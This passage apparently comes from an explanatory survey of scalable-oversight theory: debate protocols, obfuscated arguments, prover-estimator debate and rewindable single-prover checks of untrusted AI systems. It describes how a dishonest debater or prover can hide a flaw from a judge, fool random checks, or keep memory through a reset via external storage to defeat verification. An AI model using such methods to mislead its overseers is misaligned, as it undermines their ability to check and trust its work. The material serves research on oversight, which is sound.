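To check a step without reading the whole transcript, the judge must be sure that A isn't making up each part to suit the question. Cross-examination gives her this assurance by putting questions to separate copies of a debater that can't see one another's answers, so the copies have to answer consistently. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed this in *Writeup*, a report on work done at OpenAI in 2019. Without cross-examination, the judge can use the halving method, but the amount she reads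 grows with the memory the computation uses.

### When the judge's answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat an oracle whose answers are random. This gives A a new way to cheat. Suppose 20 clauses are borderline and the lawyer would pass each one half the time. If A records a pass for all 20, each entry is plausible, but the combination would occur only about once in a million runs. Irving and colleagues had noticed this problem and left it open.

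The solution is for A to state probabilities and for chance to determine the answers. At each step of the computation:

1. A states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the answers so far. For clause 612, she might say that the lawyer would pass it with probability 0.70.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If A picks 0.83 and B picks 0.45, the sum is 1.28 and the result is 0.28.
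3. If the result is at most A's stated probability, the recorded answer is "yes", and otherwise it is "no". Since 0.28 is below 0.70, clause 612 passes.
4. B can challenge the stated probability, which ends the debate. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times. B wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from 0.70, and A wins if it is close.

If B never challenges, the last recorded answer is the verdict. Neither debater can bias the random number, because it is uniformly random as long as one of them picks at random.

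Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves out a study and says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If B challenges this, human raters examine only that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

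Small errors in A's probabilities could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem needs a limit on how sensitive the result is to them. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every oracle probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × δ.

This condition makes the number of human judgements independent of T. If all of A's stated probabilities are within 1/d of the true ones, the debate is a normal run of the same computation with a slightly different oracle, and the probability of a final "yes" is off by less than K/d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, which makes this error less than 1/150. The judge therefore only has to detect errors of roughly 1/d in the one answer that B disputes. Estimating a probability that precisely takes on the order of K² samples, regardless of how many steps the computation has.

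The debaters' work grows with T, because an honest debater has to estimate the probability accurately at every step. If the full computation would output "yes" at least two thirds of the time, an honest A wins with probability above 3/5. If it would output "yes" at most one third of the time, A wins with probability below 2/5 against an honest B. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable, since a side that wins 60 per cent of single debates wins the majority of 101 debates about 98 per cent of the time.

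Much then depends on K. Suppose the question is whether most of 1,000 clauses favour the client, and the lawyer would say "yes" to each with 90 per cent probability. The verdict changes only if the probabilities fall to around 50 per cent, so K is less than 2.5. If the question is instead whether all 1,000 clauses are sound, and she is certain to pass each one, lowering every probability to 99.9 per cent lowers the contract's chance of passing from 100 to 37 per cent. K is therefore about 1,000 and K² about a million, but she could read the whole contract with 1,000 judgements.

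In general, the theorem saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. It therefore doesn't help with the paper's motivating example, a contract in which every clause matters. The protocol for fixed answers does help, but only if the lawyer's judgement of a clause never varies.

The constants are also very large. Even when K is 1, the protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the current one doesn't give a practical procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, using a slightly different protocol, and they advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust that version.

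The longer-term difficulty is that A has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) compares this to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) explains how the version of an argument that people can check could become too long to produce. An AI system might solve a problem in a million steps using shortcuts it learned in training. If the checkable version needs the square of that number, it has a trillion steps.

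### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort in bits. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits that the judge must be able to read, from the input and the transcript together, if the honest debater is always to be able to win. The length of the transcript doesn't count, and both debaters again have unlimited computing power.

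Suppose the input is 1,000 clause verdicts, and the function is 1 if all are passes. A circuit of 999 two-input AND gates computes it. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, 13 bits in all. The same method works for any circuit, so a function with a circuit of s gates has a query complexity of at most log₂ s + 3.

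The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit she reads can determine which bit she reads next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ bits she could possibly reach. If the function depends on all n bits of the input, she must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For 1,000 verdicts, the minimum is 10. A judge who chooses her queries at random, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

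The judge uses most of those 13 bits only to find where to look. The doubly-efficient model counts questions put to a person, and here at most two of the bits are clause verdicts. The paper leaves open how queries about human values would affect the total.

The main theorem is that the functions with query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with polynomial-length advice that depends only on the length of the input. The proof that every function in this class needs so few queries starts with an ordinary debate and the polynomial-size circuit that its judge would run. Alice also writes out the judge's computation, and Bob names one gate in it. The new judge then checks that gate instead of running the circuit.

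For the converse, a judge who reads at most a × log₂ n bits in any one debate can read fewer than n^a different bit positions across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round that contains none of these positions, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list which position she reads next for each possible sequence of bits she has already read, and that table serves as the advice.

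A function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input needs at least 20 queries, and the theorem allows any constant multiple of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of this size takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but the construction needs 43 if the original judge's circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³. These numbers are still very small for a computation that might take longer than the age of the universe.

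The upper bound also connects the number of bits a judge must read to an old problem in complexity theory, proving that explicit problems need large circuits. Suppose someone proved that a specific problem in NP has a query complexity of at least log₂ n + 6. Its circuits would then need at least 8n gates, because a smaller circuit would allow a debate in which the judge reads fewer bits. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. Proving that a judge must read even 16 bits instead of 10 for inputs of length 1,000, with a similar increase at other lengths, would therefore be a breakthrough. So for problems of this kind, theorists can't currently show that debate requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. Whether the number of bits stays logarithmic when debaters have limited computing power is an open question.

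### What the theorems assume about the opponent and the judge

All of these results need an honest opponent who is strong enough. Suppose we change one entry in the table about the supplier, so that waiting, followed by an objection and then arbitration, leads to a penalty. The supplier can no longer avoid a penalty, and Bob can win by objecting, whatever Alice does first. But if he doesn't see this and agrees instead, Alice offers a refund and wins, even though her claim is false.

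Irving and colleagues would train a single network to play both sides, which makes the debaters equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots. They would offset any advantage from moving first by playing each debate twice, with the roles reversed the second time. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to assume two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and instead study proofs without an opponent.

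The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, B can find it because A has written out every step and B has enough compute to repeat them all. If the debaters save time by giving some answers without the steps behind them, A may be able to make an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know that some answer is wrong but neither can tell which.

Finally, the judge must be right about the small questions. The 2018 paper includes an experiment in which the judge, a classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, after each had committed to an answer, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on particular digits, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Irving and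 colleagues think this was probably because the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have a line. Even so, the pattern shows how an opponent can look for the judge's particular weaknesses, so the judge's errors may not be random.

One assumption of the safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is that human input is good. Irving, writing for UK AISI, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. The complexity models assume that the full computation, with people answering every question, would give a good result, so a debate that reproduces that result also reproduces any errors in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

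If the lawyer reads clauses 14 and 730 together and still doesn't see that they conflict, debater B loses by pointing to them. Training the debaters on her verdicts would then teach them not to mention the conflict.

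## When a false argument hides its flaw

Debate can fail even if the judge answers every small question correctly. The honest debater still has to choose which question to put to the judge, and can't choose well without knowing where the false argument goes wrong, even if it's clear that the argument is false.

### Debates between people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described running into this difficulty while testing debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one much easier physics problem wrong, so the debated problems were too hard for the judges to solve alone.

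Barnes and Christiano fixed most of the early problems by changing the rules. To deal with evasive debaters, they made each side state a list of claims and continued the debate on one of them. They also stopped declaring a simple winner when debaters gave probabilities. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99 per cent, the liar looks better than an honest debater 98 per cent of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalises overconfidence removes this advantage.

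One remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. For "A", he picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the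 false one.

### One wrong step in a thousand

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few wrong steps make the argument invalid, but it is too long for a random search to find them. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose a judge can check 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument. If one step is wrong and the honest debater can't guide her to it, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose she initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest, with no wrong steps, or dishonest, with one. Checking 50 steps and finding no error should raise her probability that it is honest from 50 to only 51 per cent.

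The judge could reject any argument that she can't search for flaws, but she would then reject honest ones too. In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long. Of two that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, one had more than 20 statements and the other around 30, with much of each still missing. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater can also claim that a long honest argument contains a mistake he can't locate, just as an honest debater does when facing an obfuscated argument.

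For the problem to arise, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that his opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number whose prime factors nobody had found. Fast tests show that it is not prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but saying which would help to factor the number.

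Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could argue that a mistake in the proof behind the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor. If nobody finds a mistake, that is evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that a range contains none. In other fields, an expert may distrust an argument only because of an intuition formed by seeing many examples, which is hard to convey to a judge.

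Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem. It forces a debater to settle the details of his argument in advance, which was supposed to let the honest debater go straight to the flaw. But a debater with an obfuscated argument can settle all 1,000 steps in advance and answer every question about them consistently. He doesn't know which step is wrong either, so he has no reason to change his answers.

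Under cross-examination, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle even questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. These have proofs of polynomial length that a checker can verify in polynomial time with the help of random choices, so the debaters could write out the whole proof, as in doubly-efficient debate. Barnes and Christiano also say that an argument may be trustworthy if only many mistakes together could make it invalid, because random checks would then probably find one.

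### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice chooses which part to examine next.

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces a "yes" or "no", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
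2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on how the earlier ones came out. Random draws with these probabilities settle each subclaim as true or false.
4. A fixed rule combines the draws into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she earns his probability minus the result, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
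5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. At the lowest level, the human judge answers the question herself, and her answer replaces the result of the draws.

The amounts in each round are multiplied by a stake that grows every round. Alice's payoff is the sum over all rounds, and Bob loses whatever she earns.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim a 20 per cent probability and Alice says "too low". If his estimates for the subclaims imply a 90 per cent probability for the claim, she earns 0.7 times the stake on average. If they imply 20 per cent, she earns nothing in this round, but some of those estimates must be wrong, and she can continue with the worst one. If Bob still gives a true claim 20 per cent when the judge answers, Alice earns 0.8 times the final stake.

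Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge checks whichever step Alice picks in the false argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden mistake. Bob gives every step a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. If Alice picks a step and says "too low", she earns 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. To do better, she would have to know which steps are more likely to be wrong, and then the flaw would no longer be hidden from her.

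Bob also has to stay consistent with his statement that the conclusion is false. If he treated the steps as independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 were correct, and Alice could exploit the contradiction. He can instead say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong.

An obfuscated argument can be more complicated than this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that good estimates exist in general. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If a test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish, on average, answers drawn from his probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference. They repeat this until no such test finds a difference larger than a tolerated amount, δ. For q subclaims, a standard regret bound for this kind of learning limits the number of adjustments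 to the order of 2^q/δ². The final Bob may not know where the flaw is, but Alice can't predict the direction of his errors well enough to gain much.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

The same freedom lets a dishonest Bob cast doubt on a correct argument. Suppose a conclusion follows from ten lemmas, all true. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 35 per cent and each lemma 90 per cent. Since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35, his estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from his 65-point error on the conclusion. Whichever lemma she picks, he is off by only 10 points. If that lemma also rests on ten others, he can reduce his error to about one point per lemma in the next round.

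Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if, starting from the correct answer to every subclaim, changing each subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the probability that the main claim comes out true by less than ρ × ε. In the 2025 version, the main theorem sets ρ to ½, so errors must shrink by at least half from the subclaims to the main claim. With ε = 0.1, lowering the probability of every subclaim to 90 per cent must lower that of the main claim by less than 5 percentage points.

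The ten lemmas fail this test because the probability of the conclusion falls by 65 points. A conclusion that rests on the majority of five studies passes. If each study independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time, so the probability of the conclusion falls by only 0.9 points. To lower it to 35 per cent, Bob would have to give each study about a 42 per cent chance of being right, and Alice could easily profit from a 58-point error.

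This is a strong requirement. Barnes points out in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, that the requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. It also excludes the straightforward argument that a contract is sound because each of its 1,000 clauses is.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability. The original definition restricts Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his estimates for each subclaim given how the earlier ones came out. The new one uses marginal probabilities, which are each subclaim's overall chance of being true. The two definitions can differ a lot when Bob links his estimates. For example, he might give a 90 per cent chance that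 all five studies are correct and a 10 per cent chance that all five are wrong. Each study's marginal probability is still 90 per cent, but the chance that the majority is wrong is now 10 per cent, instead of the 0.9 per cent it would be if the studies were independent. UK AISI had listed the choice of definition among its open questions about the protocol.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make an argument stable in the original sense if each human judgement in it has enough independent evidence. They replace each judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, and repeat the voting at each level of the argument. The method comes from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It needs a lot of evidence. For example, five votes at each of three levels require 125 pieces for every original judgement.

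Each piece of evidence must be likely to be right whatever the others show. Five laboratories that measure a melting point with separate samples and instruments can meet this condition. They don't meet it if they all use material from one batch that has a 10 per cent chance of being contaminated. The majority is then wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, however many laboratories take part.

The judge's answers about single pieces of evidence can't establish that the pieces are independent, so someone has to know that from another source. If the pieces aren't independent, the vote may give the wrong answer, and the debate will then reward Alice for defending it. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalise this problem, but its author says no specialist has checked it.

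### What each side needs in order to win

The main theorem has two parts: completeness, which covers the case where Alice is honest, and soundness, which covers the case where Bob is honest. In the 2025 version, n is the length of the question, q is the number of subclaims per round, d is the number of levels, and η is a margin of error that can be as small as desired.

| | Completeness | Soundness |
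|---|---|---|
| Honest side | Alice | Bob |
| What it needs | The correct answer to every subclaim | A circuit of size about q × 4^q × n × d²/η² that can call on Alice's strategy |
| Opponent | Bob, with unlimited computing power | Alice, with any strategy available to her |
| Stable argument | Required | Not required |
| Guarantee | Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average | Alice earns at most P/n + η on average, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly |

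Alice's guarantee holds for each question that has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer, while Bob's holds on average over questions. Alice may therefore get a high payoff from a false argument in an individual debate.

In the proof of completeness, Alice always continues with Bob's worst estimate. If he is wrong about the main question, at some point he must either give estimates close to the truth, which contradict his previous estimate, or have his estimate compared with the judge's answer. Alice wins that round, and its stake is larger than everything she may have lost before. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, each round's stake is 80 times the previous one.

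The soundness half still holds if Alice's argument is unstable or obfuscated. A developer can therefore use the protocol without knowing whether stable arguments exist, at the risk that an honest Alice can't win. But if the developer relies on voting to create stability, the soundness half can fail, because the debate can reward wrong answers when the developer wrongly assumes independence.

A second theorem applies when Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it. If Alice can give stable arguments and answer their subclaims for nearly all questions, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly at any equilibrium, or more than 96 per cent when ε = 0.01. Developers could also use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, because the payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't find such arguments.

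The computing requirements are much less encouraging. The payoffs for honesty and dishonesty differ by only about 1/n, so training takes on the order of n debates to produce a useful signal. That is still fewer than picking subclaims at random would take, which is about as many debates as the full argument has steps. The second theorem also needs η to be of order ε/n, which makes Bob's circuit grow roughly as n³. The protocol then saves work only if the full argument is longer than that.

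Suppose the full argument has n⁴ steps and ε is 0.1. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the theorem sets q at about 164 million, so 4^q has nearly 100 million digits. For fixed ε, this factor doesn't grow with the size of the question, so it counts as a constant in the theorem. But "comparable" computing power in this sense doesn't mean that anyone could run Bob in practice.

### From an existence proof to a method

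The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. Each adjustment compares his estimates with the true answers, which take exponential computing time to find. A good Bob exists, but training might not find him. UK AISI thinks exponential time is probably necessary in general, and asks researchers either to prove this or to find natural assumptions under which a faster method works.

UK AISI also asks for protocols that work when Bob has less of a computing advantage over Alice. Having more computing power may not be enough for Bob if Alice knows things he doesn't. In a comment on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving says that Alice and Bob must share heuristics, for example because they are copies of one model. A stronger or very different Alice might know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it.

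Another gap is that most real arguments contain unstable steps. For example, Alice could interpret "Is this contract sound?" as "Is it legal?" and then provide plenty of independent evidence that it is legal, even if it would ruin the client. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows about such steps, which UK AISI considers unrealistic in ordinary language. UK AISI suspects that accidental misreadings do less harm than deliberate ones, so a weaker form of stability might be enough if the protocol prevents deliberate misreadings.

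Alice's task is also demanding, because she needs accurate probabilities for all the subclaims to find Bob's worst estimate. If she is unsure about some of them, she may continue the debate on the wrong subclaim and lose even though her argument is correct. UK AISI asks whether a theorem could require less accuracy from her.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Barnes praises the technical work but doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020. In her view, the difficulty was always to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Stability is sufficient for accepting honest arguments if Alice can also answer every subclaim. The theorem doesn't determine which real questions meet these conditions, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most do.

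Barnes sees some grounds for hope. Her debaters in the physics experiments may have relied too little on independent lines of evidence, so stable arguments might have been available. A better protocol might also let the judge tell when the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one, as with the proof behind the fast test for factors. The judge could then trust some long arguments in which every step matters. But Barnes thinks it's easy to find things that a system has learned but has no compact and stable argument for, such as translation learned without example translations.

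Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, proposes measuring how often stable arguments exist. His test questions ask whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters, not the judge, can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

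## Checking one untrusted system without an opponent

Debate needs an honest and capable opponent. Guan and colleagues say this amounts to having one of the powerful models on the overseer's side. But people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Guan and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues before them, therefore ask what a person can check with one untrusted prover and no opponent.

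The classical proofs with one prover don't relativise, so they can't check a computation that relies on a person's judgements. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no other single-prover method can efficiently check every such computation.

### Why one prover is not always enough

Their theorem uses a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer whenever that query is repeated. For any time limit t, they construct a yes-or-no problem that a computer with access to the oracle can solve in t steps, but no single prover can reliably convince a verifier of the answer if the number of queries the verifier makes is a vanishing fraction of t. When the computation itself makes no oracle queries, cryptographic proofs let a verifier check t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t.

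The contract example shows why. In one world, all 1,000 clauses are sound, and an honest prover convinces the lawyer of this. In another, only clause 612 is faulty. A cheating prover in the second world can run the honest prover's program and replace the verdict on clause 612 with "pass" wherever the program uses it. The lawyer receives exactly the messages she would receive in the first world. She can detect the difference only by reading clause 612 herself, and her 20 random readings will rarely include it.

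Asking the prover more questions doesn't help, because it can answer all of them as the honest prover would. Assuming that cheating provers have limited computing power doesn't help either, since this one needs no more computing power than an honest prover. The result holds even if the messages are long and the verifier has more computing time than the original computation needs.

A second theorem concerns claims that something exists, such as a t-bit document that passes a list of checks. The total length of the prover's messages must be at least proportional to t, even if the verifier can make many more than t queries. This is because a prover limited to short messages can direct the verifier to only a small share of the places where such a document might be.

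### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are reversed, whichever answers those are. Prover-estimator debate requires a different kind of stability, which limits the effect of small doubts about every answer.

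Suppose the lawyer wants to know whether most of the 1,000 clauses favour her client, and the result can be false only if more than 5 per cent of the judgements about individual clauses are wrong. The prover writes down all 1,000 judgements and the result. If the result is false, more than 50 of the judgements are wrong. The lawyer judges 60 random clauses herself and compares her judgements with the prover's. The probability that she finds none of the wrong ones is at most 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so she catches a false result at least about 95 per cent of the time. The same 60 checks would be enough for a record of a million judgements.

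If one wrong entry is enough to make the result false, the same confidence takes about 950 checks.

Writing down the judgements also separates the two parts of the problem. Because the record already contains the human answers, checking that it leads to the stated result is an ordinary computation, and the classical proof methods apply. Random checks test whether the recorded answers match the lawyer's judgements.

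### Keeping the prover to one record

The lawyer doesn't read the whole record, so she has to ask the prover for the entries she wants to check. She can test an answer by judging the clause herself. She also has to check that the entry contains the right question, because the prover could replace a doubtful clause with an easy one. When the contract alone determines all the questions, the prover can show that the entry contains the right one with a standard proof that needs no human judgement.

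This no longer works when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the verdicts in a first round determine which of 100 question lists the second round uses. The computation can still be robust, because all the lists give the same result if the answers are true. But suppose also that a false record based on any one list would pass the lawyer's checks 5 per cent of the time. If the prover can choose the list after hearing which entries she will check, it has 100 chances, and if these are independent, at least one false record would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. Switching lists may take only a few false verdicts in the first round, which her checks will probably miss.

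Chen and colleagues show that adding a proof that the second round's questions follow from the first round's answers does not solve the problem. The proof guarantees only that the questions follow from some record close to the true one. There may be many such records, and the prover can still choose among them.

Their solution is to make the prover commit to its record before it receives the questions. In one version, the prover first sends a checksum of each round's answers. The checksum works like the check digit in an ISBN, which changes whenever any one other digit changes, but it is long enough that at most one record close to the true one matches it. The contract alone determines the first round's questions, and therefore the first record. That record and its checksum determine the second round, and later rounds follow in the same way. The protocol divides the permitted fraction ε of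 wrong answers among the rounds so that the total error stays within ε.

In another version, the prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record, called a Merkle hash. The prover can later reveal single entries and prove that they belong to the record. To reveal two different versions of one entry, it would need to find two inputs with the same hash, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. The verifier checks 2/ε random entries, or 40 when ε is 5 per cent, and accepts a false result at most half the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this error.

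In the resource requirements that Chen and colleagues give, ℓ is the number of human judgements in the full computation, d is the number of rounds in which they occur, D is the length of the longest chain of steps, and n is the length of the input. The first two protocols accept a false result with probability at most 2^(−σ). The entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Computation and method | Judgements the verifier needs | Verifier's computing time | Exchanges of messages | Works against |
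|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D | Any prover |
| Robust, questions depend on answers, checksums | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | Any prover |
| Robust, questions depend on answers, hash | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Efficient provers |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | log n | Efficient provers |

The first two protocols reduce human judgements more than computing time. With a million judgements (D), an ε of 5 per cent and chains of 20 steps (ℓ), the term εℓD is also a million. The hash removes this term, but the guarantee then depends on an unproven assumption about what a cheating prover can compute.

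### Oracles with algebraic structure

The last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite set of numbers, meaning that its answers follow a formula that uses only low powers of the input.

The prover encodes all its questions as one polynomial G, where G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second and so on. It encodes the answers as a polynomial F. If every answer is right, F(z) equals O(G(z)) at every point z, where O is the oracle. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks a random point u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and makes one oracle query to check whether F(u) = O(G(u)).

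One query is enough because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. With 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 10, F and O(G) have degree at most 10,000, so if they differ, they agree at no more than 10,000 points. If there are 2^64 possible points, a false answer passes with probability about 5 in 10^16, apart from the chance of breaking the commitments.

A random u will almost never correspond to a real question, so this method can't use a person as the oracle. Chen and colleagues suggest a database instead, because there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of this polynomial at a random point is generally a weighted sum over all the entries, so someone trustworthy must have processed the whole database to answer a single query. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple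 machine learning model could learn.

### Resetting the prover

A developer who runs an AI system on her own machine can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Cryptographers don't usually give the verifier this power. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used it to define rewindable interactive proofs.

The prover works out its record but doesn't send it. The verifier saves the prover's state at that point and restores it before asking for each entry. When the lawyer asks about clause 612, the prover has no memory of her question about clause 47. Its answer depends only on the saved state and the current question, so its answers for all the entries form a fixed record, even though nobody has written them down. In the example with 100 question lists, the prover would have to choose a list without knowing which other entries the lawyer will check.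 Cross-examination in debate achieves the same effect by questioning separate copies of a debater.

Random checks could still miss a single false step in the computation from the record to the result, so the prover encodes the record and the steps with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different records differ in at least a fixed share of positions, and a few queries can show whether the encoded steps are valid.

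For a computation with S steps, n input bits and m output bits, the main theorem gives these costs, again leaving out most logarithmic factors:

- The verifier reads the description of the computation once, which takes time n + m + S, and can reuse the result for every later input.
- For each input, the verifier spends time n + m + 1/ε and needs about 1/ε human judgements.
- The prover spends time n + m + S + 1/ε, so its work grows in proportion to the original computation.
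- The parties exchange a logarithmic number of messages, with a total length of about 1/ε.

A false result passes a single run at most one time in three. When ε is 5 per cent, each run takes 36 judgements, so 13 runs take 468 and bring the error below one in a million. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage partly because AI systems are putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain search problems take. AI systems discovered these results, which are still under review.

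However, the prover must have no memory that survives the reset. If it can write to a file or post a note on a website, it can record the question about clause 47, read the record after the reset and adjust its answer about clause 612. Guan and colleagues state that such external storage breaks the guarantee. Developers would therefore have to isolate the prover completely during the check, which is harder for an agent that normally uses a browser and other programs than for a model that only returns text.

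Guan and colleagues also took an existing cryptographic proof system for an ordinary computation, one that involves no human judgements, and replaced its commitments with resets. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from a weaker security requirement, because a prover under the verifier's control gets only one attempt per run and can't search offline for a false proof that happens to pass.

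### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the kind of judge that Irving and colleagues used for debate, a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. The computation takes many random six-pixel views of one image, runs the classifier on each, and determines whether most views support a proposed digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26, about 67 million.

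The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements at every size, because the robustness of the computations stayed at about 30 per cent. At the largest size, direct evaluation used 840,000 times as many judgements and took about eight times as long as the verifier. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. That ratio would fall if each judgement took longer, since in the test both methods only looked up answers that the classifier had given in advance.

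Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not a realistic test of scalable oversight. They chose 50 images for which the smallest computation accepted the right digit and was at least 12.5 per cent robust. All the provers in the reported runs were honest, so the evidence that the protocol catches false claims comes from the theorem.

The task was also easy to check without a prover. If at least 30 per cent of the answers must change to reverse the majority, then at least 80 per cent of the views agree. A verifier could ask the classifier about 125 random views and take the majority, with about the same chance of error as in the experiment (less than one in a trillion). The protocol would be more useful for a robust computation in which many later steps depend on the judgements and a random sample of answers isn't enough to determine the result.

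### A checker who makes mistakes

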